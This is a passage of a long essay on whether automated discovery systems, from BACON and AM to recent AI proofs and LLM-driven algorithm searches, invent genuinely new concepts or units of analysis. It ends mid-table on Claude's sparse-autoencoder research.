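BACON can't divide a current by a label, so it gives each wire a number equal to the current through that wire with battery A. This number explains nothing yet, because it matches the current by definition. BACON then switches to battery B and reuses the same numbers. Every current is now 1.144 times the wire's number, and with battery C every current is 1.600 times it. The definition didn't guarantee that the ratio would be the same for every wire. Physicists call the wire's number conductance, and the multipliers give BACON a second property, the battery's voltage.

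This nearly meets the standard for a unit change. Conductance has a definition and a measurement, and it accounts for differences between wires that the program could not express before. BACON arrived at mass in a similar way from collisions, and at specific heat (how much heat a substance needs to warm up) from mixing liquids.

Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983) write in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* that BACON "invents" the concept of specific heat, but the history they give suggests a smaller claim. Before Joseph Black found the law of specific heat in about 1760, people commonly held that the final temperature of a mixture depended on the masses or volumes of its ingredients, but not on which substances they were. Black used measurements that were 25 to 35 years old, and much of his achievement was recognizing that the substance mattered. BACON didn't have to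 recognize this, because its input already had a column for the substance.

The programmers' other choices also affected whether BACON found a law and how quickly. Langley and Zytkow note that BACON fails on Black's law if it varies the masses before the temperatures, because its rules cannot find the resulting curve. *The Search for Regularity* (Langley, Zytkow and colleagues, 1984) describes BACON.6, a version whose user had to specify which forms of equation to consider. When Langley, Bradshaw and Simon added to BACON.5 an assumption that laws treat similar objects alike, along with two smaller shortcuts, it found Black's law in 23 seconds instead of 8,433.

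In its work on chemistry, BACON.5 found new numbers for the substances it was given but could not propose a new kind of part that made them up. For each element, the program divided the weight used in a reaction by the volume of the compound produced. The results for hydrogen in water, ammonia and ethylene were 0.0892, 0.1338 and 0.0892, which are 2, 3 and 2 times a common divisor of 0.0446. The corresponding divisors were 0.715 for oxygen and 0.625 for nitrogen. Dividing these by hydrogen's gives about 16 and 14, the relative atomic weights of oxygen and nitrogen. BACON.5 had therefore worked out relative atomic weights without any concept of an atom. Langley and colleagues suggested that a future version could respond to a common divisor by proposing that matter comes in indivisible pieces.

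Zytkow's successor program, FAHRENHEIT, made some use of anomalies. Once it had a law, it changed one quantity in larger and larger steps until the law failed, then narrowed down where the failure began. It gave this limit a name and looked for a law governing it. For example, the law for mixing water and mercury stops working where the water freezes. But FAHRENHEIT recorded only where a law failed and did not explain why.

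### AM and the language it was written in

Douglas Lenat's program AM worked on mathematics, where it had no measurements to fit. Lenat reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) that AM began with elementary concepts from set theory and 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for creating and judging new concepts. In one hour it rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts and theorems, including the natural numbers, arithmetic and the fact that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way.

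AM's route to numbers shows how its heuristics worked. AM had a test that counted two lists as equal if both were empty, or if their first items matched and the rest of the lists were equal. One heuristic was to generalise a test by dropping a condition. Without the condition that the first items match, any two lists of the same length pass, and the idea of "same length" leads easily to the idea of a number. AM later defined multiplication, and from it the divisors of a number. Another heuristic was to look at a function's extreme cases, such as numbers with very few divisors. These include the primes, which have exactly two.

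Few of AM's other concepts were both new and useful. For example, it combined "are *x* and *y* equal?" with "insert this into a set" into an operation that puts the answer, true or false, into a set. One of its better finds was a geometric use for a conjecture about primes: any angle up to 180 degrees is within one degree of the sum of two angles that each measure 0, 1 or a prime number of degrees.

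AM's progress then stalled. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attribute this to AM's inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. Lenat therefore built EURISKO to revise its heuristics in the same way as its concepts. He applied it to eight domains, including the design of naval fleets.

Revising heuristics was harder than revising mathematical concepts. In 1984, Lenat and Brown traced AM's success to the language it used. AM stored its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a programming language whose design draws heavily on mathematics. A small change to one of these programs, such as dropping a condition, therefore often produces another meaningful piece of mathematics. Small changes to a heuristic written as one long block of Lisp are less likely to produce anything meaningful. Lenat solved this representation problem himself by designing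 a new language for EURISKO, which split each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts so that small changes usually made sense again.

Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, concludes from this that any discovery program needs expressions whose form closely matches their meaning. Haase also observes that AM did not fulfill its apparent promise, since no line of automated mathematicians followed it.

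Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, had a more basic complaint, that Lenat's techniques remained obscure despite the program's impressive performance. If readers can't tell which rules produced a concept, they can't tell how much of it Lenat built in, which makes it hard to judge whether AM invented it.

AM's concepts easily meet two parts of the standard, because each was a program that anyone could run to check whether something was an example. But they did not explain anomalies. AM pursued whatever its heuristics scored as interesting, and Lenat wrote the scoring rules.

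### Who chooses the columns?

David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter turned this worry into a general criticism of artificial intelligence in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy* (1992). They argue that a central part of thinking is turning a confusing mass of data into a useful description, and that many programs skip this step because people write the descriptions by hand. BACON is one of their main examples. Kepler had many kinds of data, each open to many readings, so preparing a table with just the two right columns depends heavily on hindsight.

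Chalmers and colleagues argue that perception cannot be separated from the rest of thinking, even in principle, because a useful description depends on the context in which someone needs it. They therefore reject one possible defense of BACON, that some other program could fill in the table and pass it on.

Simon's group had given much of its answer nine years earlier. Bradshaw and colleagues wrote that discovery involves several processes, including gathering data and inventing instruments, and that BACON mainly models the step from given data to a law. They wanted to know whether simple rules are enough for that step when a program has the historical scientist's data. In 1982, Langley, Bradshaw and Simon had also acknowledged that BACON.5 needed "carefully selected" variables from someone else.

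This is a good defence of what BACON was built to show, since Kepler and Black did inherit data from other people and finding a law in it was still hard. But Chalmers and colleagues seem to be right about the invention of units, because that is the step BACON leaves out. A research agent whose tools return a table of neuron activations starts from the same position as BACON.

### Inventing a relation

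Inductive logic programming is a branch of machine learning in which programs learn logical rules from examples. Some of these programs can add a property or relation that nobody gave them, which is known as predicate invention. Suppose a program knows who is whose mother and who is whose father, and has to learn what a grandparent is. Using only those two relations, it needs four rules, for a mother's mother, a mother's father, a father's mother and a father's father. It could instead invent a relation, *p*:

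p(x, y) if mother(x, y)

p(x, y) if father(x, y)

grandparent(x, z) if p(x, y) and p(y, z)

That takes three rules, and *p* is what we call "parent". If the program then reused *p* to learn "great-grandparent", it would need only one more rule, rather than the eight it would need without *p*.

The definition of *p* is exact, and anyone with the family records can check where it applies. But the four original rules were already correct, so *p* shortens the account without explaining anything new. Its value depends on how much we care about short descriptions. Conductance did more than *p*, because it predicted currents that BACON had not used to define it.

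*A Framework for Empirical Discovery* (Langley and Nordhausen, 1986) includes a similar case, in which a program builds "brother-in-law" out of "brother" and "spouse". It lists six ways for a program to define new terms: formulas, intrinsic properties, composite objects, classes of objects, composite relations and classes of relations. Langley and Nordhausen did not claim the list was complete, but it still usefully describes these programs' limits, since each program could form concepts only in the ways its programmers had provided.

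### Variables from raw data

Neural networks offered a way to learn the variables themselves from observations. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018; final version 2020) introduced a system called SciNet, in which one network compresses observations into a few numbers. A second network receives those numbers and a question, such as where a particle will be at a later time. It has to answer without seeing the observations, so the numbers must contain whatever information from them the answer depends on.

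In one test, Iten and colleagues gave SciNet the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and trained it to predict them week by week, using simulated data with circular orbits. SciNet learned to store two combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. In effect, it had put the Sun at the centre, an arrangement that was already built into BACON's table.

SciNet's designers helped it by requiring the stored numbers to change by a fixed amount each week. Seen from the Sun, Earth advances by about 6.9 degrees a week and Mars by about 3.7, so those angles satisfy the rule, as does any mixture of them. Mars as seen from Earth speeds up, slows down and sometimes moves backwards, so the rule excludes the Earth-centred description and leaves little except the Sun-centred one. Simplicity of this kind is a reasonable requirement, and physicists use it too, but here people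 had picked a version of it that suited the answer.

*Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (Li, Gu and Wu, 2024) describes a later system that simultaneously learns its variables and how they change. From the same planetary data, it too learned mixtures of the two Sun-centred angles. It predicted far better with two variables than with one, and adding a third or fourth improved the predictions only slightly.

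In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) started from video. A single frame of their pendulum video contains 49,152 numbers, though an angle and a speed are enough to describe the pendulum's motion. They trained a network to predict the next frames through a narrower layer, then measured how many dimensions that layer's activations occupy. The method counts each point's neighbours within a given distance. If doubling the distance doubles the count, the points lie along a line, and if it quadruples the count, they lie on a surface. A second network then compressed the activations to that many variables.

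The counts were right for the systems where physicists know the answer: two for a pendulum, four for a double pendulum and six for an elastic double pendulum. Chen and colleagues rounded each estimate to the nearest even number because positions and speeds come in pairs. This is sensible, but it brings some physics into a method they describe as needing none.

The variables also worked well for prediction. When a network predicts many frames ahead, its errors build up and the picture often blurs, but passing each prediction through the small set of variables largely prevented this. It was hard to say what the variables were, though. To recover the pendulum's angle from them, the team had to train another network on labelled examples, and its estimates were off by about 6 degrees on average. The team also applied the method to flames and a lava lamp, which have no standard set of variables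 to compare with, and left translating the variables into human physics to future work.

These variables only partly meet the standard. Anyone with the trained network can compute them, but two laboratories that trained separate networks could get different variables even if they agreed on how many a flame has. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) describes a successor that makes the variables change more smoothly over time, which makes them easier to use but doesn't show what they mean.

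### AI-Newton

*AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) returned to explicit formulas. Its program works through 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and slopes, starting with positions, lengths, times, arithmetic and differentiation. In an average run, limited to 1,200 rounds of analysis, it defined about 90 concepts and found about 50 general laws, including energy conservation and a version of Newton's second law.

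Some of its concepts are intrinsic properties like BACON's, and their definitions include how to measure them. For example, the mass of a ball is defined as how far the ball stretches a standard spring when hung from it. Two laboratories could follow that definition and get the same value.

AI-Newton also responds to failures of its own laws. It finds that total kinetic energy, the energy of motion, stays the same when balls collide elastically. That law fails when a ball is attached to a spring, so the program looks for a simple term that would restore it. The term it finds, elastic potential energy, depends on how far the spring is stretched. The program finds terms for gravity in the same way, and together these terms give the general law of energy conservation.

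Potential energy has a definition and a measurement, and it explains an anomaly that AI-Newton itself came across. On those three points, it is the best case among these programs. It is a weaker case on the further check from the first section, whether the new unit was already among the options the tools allowed. Fang and colleagues gave the program a language with ready-made forms for properties of objects, sums over objects and conserved quantities, and potential energy fits those forms. They acknowledge that ideas such as inertia and the principles of quantum mechanics are hard to express as formulas of this kind.

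That check can be too strict. Every discoverer, including Newton, works in some language, so no concept could pass if it had to lie outside all of them. It seems fairer to ask whether someone designed the language with the answer in mind. Someone clearly did for AI-Newton, whose language was made for mechanics. Language models now write and search for programs in general-purpose programming languages, which are much less tailored to any one answer.

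One result from AI-Newton suggests a different limit. In some runs it defined mass by how far a ball stretches a spring (gravitational mass), and in others by how fast a ball on a spring oscillates (inertial mass). The program can detect that the two always have the same value, and it then keeps only one to avoid storing redundant concepts. Einstein thought this coincidence needed an explanation, and it became a starting point for general relativity.

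## Have machines found new concepts in games and mathematics?

The programs in the last section mostly rediscovered what people already knew. More recent systems have gone beyond human knowledge in chess, Go and mathematics, so people can't have supplied everything the systems found. But much of what they found is a result or a technique rather than a concept. A result, such as a winning move or a proof that a statement is true, solves one problem, while a technique gets results on other problems too. A concept is something that people can define, recognise in new cases and build on. For example, the answer to a multiplication problem is a result, long multiplication is a technique, and zero is a concept. In interpretability, a new technique would correspond to a method change and a new concept to a unit change.

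### Human concepts in a program that taught itself

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) searched its network for concepts that human players use. They started with quantities that a conventional chess program calculates by formula, such as king safety and mobility. At each layer, and at many points in training, they fitted a probe, a linear formula that predicts one of these quantities from the layer's activations. If a probe also works on positions it wasn't fitted to, the layer carries that information in an easily readable form.

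Probes worked for many of the concepts. The researchers also inferred the value of each chess piece from AlphaZero's estimates of who was winning. During training, these values settled close to the ones in beginners' books, where a knight is worth about three pawns and a rook about five.

This is good evidence that a system can arrive at concepts nobody gave it, which Boden would call psychological novelty. But fitting a probe requires knowing the concept's value for each position, so the method can only find concepts someone can already calculate.

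### Concepts that human games lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. AlphaZero picks a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers compared the line it preferred with lines it explored and rejected, and searched for a direction *v* in the network's activations that ranks positions in the preferred line, *z*⁺, above the matching positions in a rejected line, *z*⁻:

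v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

The search also favoured directions with few non-zero weights. Each direction it found was a candidate concept.

Some candidates might already be familiar to chess players, and others might be impossible to learn, so the team applied two filters. To test for novelty, they built one set of basic directions from AlphaZero's games and another from human games, and kept a candidate only if AlphaZero's set could rebuild it more accurately than the human set could. To test for teachability, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet play such moves and trained it on positions where the concept was prominent. They kept the candidate if this version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind.

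Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and solved a second set based on the same concepts. The researchers gave them no verbal definitions of the concepts. The players' scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%.

Each set had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the smallest of these gains is a single puzzle. The study also had no comparison group, and the right answer was always AlphaZero's move, so the players may have picked up a general habit of playing like a computer instead of a particular concept. Teaching some players one concept and testing them on another would help separate these explanations.

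Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, people had to extract them. AlphaZero was trained to win, and its training doesn't produce definitions of the concepts it uses. Before Schut and colleagues could search for a concept, they had to decide what form it would take. They chose a direction in the network's activation space, which was already a standard unit of analysis. They found new directions, and possibly new ideas about chess, but not a new unit of analysis.

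### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its most famous move, the 37th of the second game, was a shoulder hit, in which a player places a stone diagonally next to an opponent's stone. Players had used shoulder hits for centuries, but rarely so far from the edge of the board at that stage of the game, so the move was a surprising use of an existing concept.

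AlphaGo's effect on human play went well beyond one move. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and others published an analysis of 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. They judged each move by comparing it with the one a strong Go program would choose. After AlphaGo, professionals played better and more often made moves that had not appeared in the same situation before. These novel moves also became more strongly associated with good play.

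Part of the rise probably comes from players memorising sequences from Go programs, which became widely available in the same years. The measure counts new moves, so it doesn't show whether players also learned new concepts. Some may well have learned them, but they had to work them out from the programs' moves and estimates of who was winning, as the grandmasters did in chess.

### A faster algorithm made from known parts

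In mathematics we can read the proof. In October 2026 an internal Anthropic model produced a proof that overturned two long-standing assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems.

The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of *n* whole numbers contains three that add up to zero. A well-known algorithm takes about *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the standard algorithm takes about *n*³ steps. Most theorists believed that nobody could lower either exponent, mainly because many people had tried and failed, according to *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Each problem also has 15 to 20 equivalents, and a faster algorithm for one problem would give faster algorithms for all its equivalents.

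*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplifies and strengthens the model's proof, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a billion numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 instead of 2 saves less than 2% of the steps, even ignoring the new algorithm's extra overhead, so the result matters only for theory.

The result depends on a new way to multiply a tall, thin table of numbers by a short, wide one. Each entry of the product combines a row of the first table with a column of the second. Fast algorithms save work by sharing multiplications among many entries, so it is hard to save more by computing only some of the entries. The new algorithm starts from a fast method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and carries out only the steps that contribute to the desired entries, and the proof shows that there are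 few such steps. Other researchers had already shown that an algorithm like this would speed up 3SUM and APSP.

The proof contains a new technique but seems to need no new objects. The model's original version introduced some parts of its own, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams could replace these with citations to existing work. An apparent invention in a machine's proof may therefore be a known idea under another name.

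People had also come close to the technique. Vassilevska Williams had suggested the same approach to students in 2019, and one of them, Shyan Akmal, tried it on several multiplication methods and wrote up the attempts in 2023. The attempts did not include Coppersmith's method. After seeing the proof, Vassilevska Williams gave two publicly available Claude models without internet access Akmal's notes, Coppersmith's paper and a paper stating related conjectures. Both models refuted the conjectures in under half an hour, and a second prompt produced the algorithm needed for 3SUM and APSP. Without the notes, neither model refuted the conjectures in three attempts.

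This suggests finding the approach was the hard part, at least for the public models. The notes were unpublished, so the internal model probably found the approach itself. That is a real achievement, though the approach drew heavily on the field's existing work, and Vassilevska Williams thinks other researchers were similarly close.

Later that month OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, another assumption about how long certain problems must take to solve. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs. People can sometimes simplify a machine's argument within days, which makes it easier to see what is new.

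### A proof that nobody can explain yet

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. The error in the usual estimate of the number of primes up to *x* is a sum of waves. Each wave comes from a zero of a certain function, which is an input where the function equals 0. A zero with real part β produces a wave that grows like *x* to the power β. Under the hypothesis, β is one half for all the zeros that matter here, so every wave grows like the square root of *x*. If some zero had a β of 0.6, its wave would grow like *x* to the power 0.6, which is about 16 times the square root of *x* when *x* is a trillion.

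On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis made with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step of a proof follows from the rules. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

An illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components. The hardest part puts an upper limit, only slightly above the square root of *x*, on certain sums over primes. The limit holds throughout very long ranges, such as 10,000 to 1,000,000, and there are always more such ranges further out. A wave that grew faster would eventually exceed the limit, so β can't be more than one half. It can't be less either, because the zeros come in pairs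 whose real parts add up to 1.

The proof gets its upper limit from advanced but established tools, including the theta lift, a standard way to turn one highly symmetric function into another. Unusually, the proof chains together about √*x* theta lifts.

The best candidate for a new concept comes from Alpöge's explanation of the chain. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov introduced a way to prove an analogue of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. His method uses multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at a point. For example, (t − 3)² vanishes twice at t = 3, which we can detect because its derivative is also 0 there. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so it was unclear what could replace multiplicity for them. According to Alpöge, each theta lift in the chain plays that role, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge had steered the work towards the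 right setting and supplied the toy problem that prompted the idea.

This substitute for multiplicity will be a new concept if mathematicians can state what it is and use it on other problems, which they currently can't do. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, an expert on Lean and number theory, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In Quanta Magazine's article *Transformation*, one expert says that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person". The article also says that this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise.

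Comments on the claimed proof so far mostly describe it as an enormous combination of known mathematics. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. On the day of the announcement, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had understood them, and put the claimed proof last.

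Work on understanding the proof has begun. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* is a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements in classical language but does not yet prove any of them outright. A shorter version of the Lean proof also appeared within a week.

The library is full of exact definitions. Rubinstein reports that a checker went through 1,484,729 declarations (definitions, theorems and similar items) on which the main theorems depend, and the illustrated guide maps 107 of them. Someone still has to find out which of the others contain an idea worth teaching, and there may be very few.

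### A trick that became a method

The Cohen–Lenstra conjectures give a clearer example. Whole numbers break into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. If we allow numbers of the form a + b√−5, then 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. For each such system, a finite collection called the class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails. Its elements can be added together, and one of them is zero.

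In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often class groups of various kinds occur. For systems built from the square root of a negative number, like the one above, they predicted that a class group has on average exactly 2 elements *x* with 5*x* = 0, one of which is always zero. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had already proved in 1971 that the average is 2 for 3*x* = 0. For 5*x* = 0, no one could prove even that the average is finite.

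In December 2026 Google DeepMind proved that the average is 2. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), a team of AI agents called Cogentic found the proof under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Cogentic first showed that the average grows at most very slowly, then that it stays bounded, then that it is greater than 1, and finally that it is exactly 2, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026).

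The central trick is to study *x* together with its double, *y*. The condition 5*x* = 0 then becomes two shorter conditions:

2x = y and 2y = −x

Substituting the first into the second gives 4x = −x, which is 5x = 0 again. The advantage is that the two equations, written as x + x − y = 0 and y + y + x = 0, have only three terms each. In the early 2000s, Manjul Bhargava had shown how to represent three elements that add up to zero by a cube with a whole number at each corner. Cogentic could therefore describe the problem using two such cubes that share a face. Counting the pairs of cubes was still difficult. Cogentic counted them by using ergodic theory, which studies how moving points spread out over a space, to show that the errors in the count average out to zero.

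Bhargava's cubes and ergodic theory were both already established, so the proof reached its result through an ingenious combination of existing ideas. Pagano then studied the finished proof and recognised a general method for any odd prime, based on what the paper calls relation lattices. A relation lattice records all the whole-number combinations of some chosen elements that sum to zero. For *x* and *y*, it contains (2, −1), because 2*x* − *y* = 0, and (1, 2), because *x* + 2*y* = 0. Every other relation is a combination of these two. Similar short relations exist for other primes. If 7*x* = 0, then *x*, *y* = 2*x* and *z* = 4*x* satisfy 2*x* = *y*, 2*y* = *z* and 2*z* = *x*.

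Pagano gave the method back to the agents. Cogentic used it to find a new proof of Davenport and Heilbronn's theorem. It also proved that the size of the class group is a multiple of 3 for a positive proportion of these systems, and for a positive proportion of the ones built from square roots of positive numbers. Another set of DeepMind agents, Aletheia 2, used the method to improve the best upper limit for the prime 7.

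The relation lattice is the strongest example of a new concept in these proofs. It has a definition, anyone can check whether a relation belongs to it, and it has led to results beyond the one it came from. Lists of relations are old in mathematics, but their use here is new. The same is true of many of the units that interpretability researchers borrowed from other fields.

Cogentic found the particular trick, and Pagano turned it into a general idea with help from Aletheia 2, which broke Cogentic's long output into pieces a person could follow. Cogentic's designers had told it to prove a theorem and barred the agent that assigned the work from holding mathematical opinions of its own, so we don't know what Cogentic would have done if asked for a general concept instead.

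### What a proof checker leaves undecided

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, quoted in *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026), called an earlier AI proof "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the computer that beat the world chess champion. The comparison holds in one respect, since a chess game has a winner and Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, whether or not anyone understands what happened. A system can therefore search far beyond what people can follow. Cogentic also checked its work along the way, using reviewing agents that treated every step as wrong until they had a proof of it and saved correct intermediate results even from failed drafts. Programs such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which search for better algorithms, use automatic scores for a similar purpose.

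Nobody has a checker like this for a new unit of analysis. Even the tiny cat-and-car network has several exact descriptions, so a program that checked only for errors would accept all of them.

Mathematicians also had the advantage of knowing exactly what they had to prove. Lean's main library contained the exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge's proof existed, and the checkers confirmed that the proof's conclusion was that statement. A new unit of analysis changes what researchers have to show, which was also the problem with answer keys for toy models.

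A proof checker also does not assess explanations. Torres describes a 2026 paper by Alexander Bastounis and others on OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They found that the Lean proof did not match the written proof that OpenAI published with it. The Lean proof is still enough to establish the theorem, but an interpretability result is itself an explanation, so if the explanation is wrong, there is no separate proof to establish the result.

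Mathematicians judge concepts more slowly, by whether other people find them useful. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026) tells students that the aim is to understand, not to be the first to prove something by pressing a button. McBurnett quotes a lecture in which Tao argues that the field should reward people for giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof".

Interpretability researchers could adapt this test by giving a proposed unit to agents that didn't help invent it and checking whether the unit helps them predict the effects of interventions on networks they haven't studied. This would take much longer than running Lean, and someone would first have to state the unit clearly enough for others to use.

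## What does automated search over algorithms and training objectives find?

In mathematics, a search system can use a proof checker to confirm that it has succeeded. Most research has no equivalent, but many problems have a number to improve, such as a classifier's error rate or a program's running time. Researchers now use language models to search for code that improves these numbers, and the results often beat human designs. Almost all of these results are method changes. A few come closer to a new concept, and they suggest what a search would need to produce a new unit of analysis.

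### Propose, score, repeat

Bernardino Romera-Paredes and others at Google DeepMind described FunSearch in *Nature* in January 2024. In each round, a language model writes a short program, an evaluator runs and scores it, and the best programs so far go into the model's prompt for the next round.

One problem given to FunSearch was to choose as many points as possible from a grid without any three lying on a line. Each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, and three points form a line if their values in every coordinate are either all the same or all different. People wrote the main program, which goes through the points in order of priority and keeps each one that doesn't complete a line with points already kept. The language model could rewrite only the function that assigns priorities. In eight dimensions, a function that puts points without any 2s first keeps 256 points. FunSearch found a function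 that keeps 512, while the largest previously known set had 496.

The search varied how points were ranked, while the definition of a line, the main program and the score stayed fixed. But when the researchers read a program it had found for a related problem, they saw that the program built a set with a symmetry they hadn't known about. They then limited the search to sets with that symmetry and found larger ones.

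AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies the same loop to longer programs. The user describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program (*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026), and typically supplies the evaluator too (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2025) used AlphaEvolve to find a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication in its Gemini models, which made the multiplication 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The result of the multiplication still has to be correct, so the search could change only how the computer calculates it.

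### A loss function with a dip in it

A search can also look for a training objective, the quantity that training tries to make small. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, searched for objectives that teach a language model which of two answers people prefer. The standard objective at the time was direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let *x* measure how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, so that *x* starts at 0. DPO's loss is

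log(1 + e⁻ˣ)

which falls steadily as *x* rises. OpenAI's GPT-4 proposed about 100 replacements in code. For each one, the researchers trained the same model on the same data, scored its conversation on a benchmark and returned the score to GPT-4. They named one of the strongest results DiscoPOP:

(1 − s) · log(1 + e⁻ˣ) + s · e⁻ˣ, where s = 1/(1 + e^(−x/0.05))

The weight *s* moves from 0 to 1 as *x* passes through 0. DiscoPOP therefore matches DPO when the model leans towards the rejected answer and switches to another known loss, the exponential, when it leans towards the preferred one.

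| x | DPO loss | DiscoPOP loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| −0.1 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

The switch creates a dip just below 0, so at the start of training the model can lower its loss by moving slightly towards the rejected answer. Few people would have designed this deliberately. Lu and colleagues suggest that the dip might help by adding randomness, but they also suspect that the model got stuck in it in one test, where it kept writing negative film reviews when it was supposed to write positive ones.

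DiscoPOP raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 on a separate conversation test from 11.2% to 13.2%, with a standard error of about one point on each figure. On summarisation it did about as well as DPO. The researchers inferred from the formula that a good objective might blend the two losses and might not need a single minimum. This is advice about the shape of a loss, and both of the blended losses were already familiar.

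More recent searches have found similar kinds of results. In *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve on games in which players have incomplete information. AlphaEvolve found a variant of an existing method that discounts past results differently depending on how volatile they are.

### A rule that chooses what to predict

The best case for a new concept comes from a search that didn't use a language model. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. People usually also have it predict some quantity, most often value, which is the total reward it can expect from its current position. In 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* tested whether a search could find alternatives to such basic concepts. It used the search to determine both what the agent should predict and how it should learn from the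 predictions.

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, went much further. Its agents output extra lists of numbers with no meaning assigned in advance. A second network was the learning rule, setting targets for those numbers and for the agent's behaviour. The researchers adjusted this network so that agents trained with it earned more reward. The resulting rule beat hand-designed ones on Atari video games. It also worked on games not used in the search, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), and a version developed on a wider range of games did better still.

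Oh and colleagues examined the unlabelled numbers and found that some carried information about upcoming large rewards and about how undecided the agent's future choices would be. The rule had produced predictions of useful quantities without anyone specifying them in advance. As units, though, these quantities are about as hard to define precisely as the variables that earlier networks learned from videos of pendulums, and the researchers described them by comparison with quantities that already had names.

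*Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022), an older project, shows how people can get further by studying what a search finds. The search produced a learned function that controls how an agent's behaviour changes between updates. The researchers worked out what the function was doing and used that to write a new algorithm as an explicit formula, which others could read and reuse.

### Claude and the sparse autoencoder

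In early 2026, David Chanin tried a search of this kind on an interpretability method. He used *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It contains 16,384 made-up features, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space. Some tend to occur together, and others occur only when a broader one does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The SAE receives only the combined activations, but researchers know the true features and can score how well it recovers them.

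They use two main scores. The first, F1, treats each SAE entry as a detector for the true feature it most resembles. It combines precision (how often the feature is present when the entry is active) with recall (how often the entry is active when the feature is present):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An entry that never fires when its feature is absent but misses a fifth of the feature's occurrences scores 0.89. The second score pairs entries with true features one to one and averages the cosine of the angle between the paired directions, so a perfect match scores 1.

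The best existing design was the Matryoshka SAE, whose dictionary has nested sections, each trained to rebuild the activations without the later ones. It scored 0.88 on F1 and 0.78 on directions. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the benchmark and a file of instructions, then ran it in a loop in which it chose an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE for about 20 minutes and wrote a report. F1 reached 0.95 overnight. Within another day, with some suggestions from Chanin, it reached 0.97, the same as a classifier trained on the correct labels. The direction score rose to 0.84, which was close to the limit, since Chanin later found that an SAE of this size gets only about 0.87 even with perfect codes.

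Five changes produced the gain:

| Change | Where it came from |
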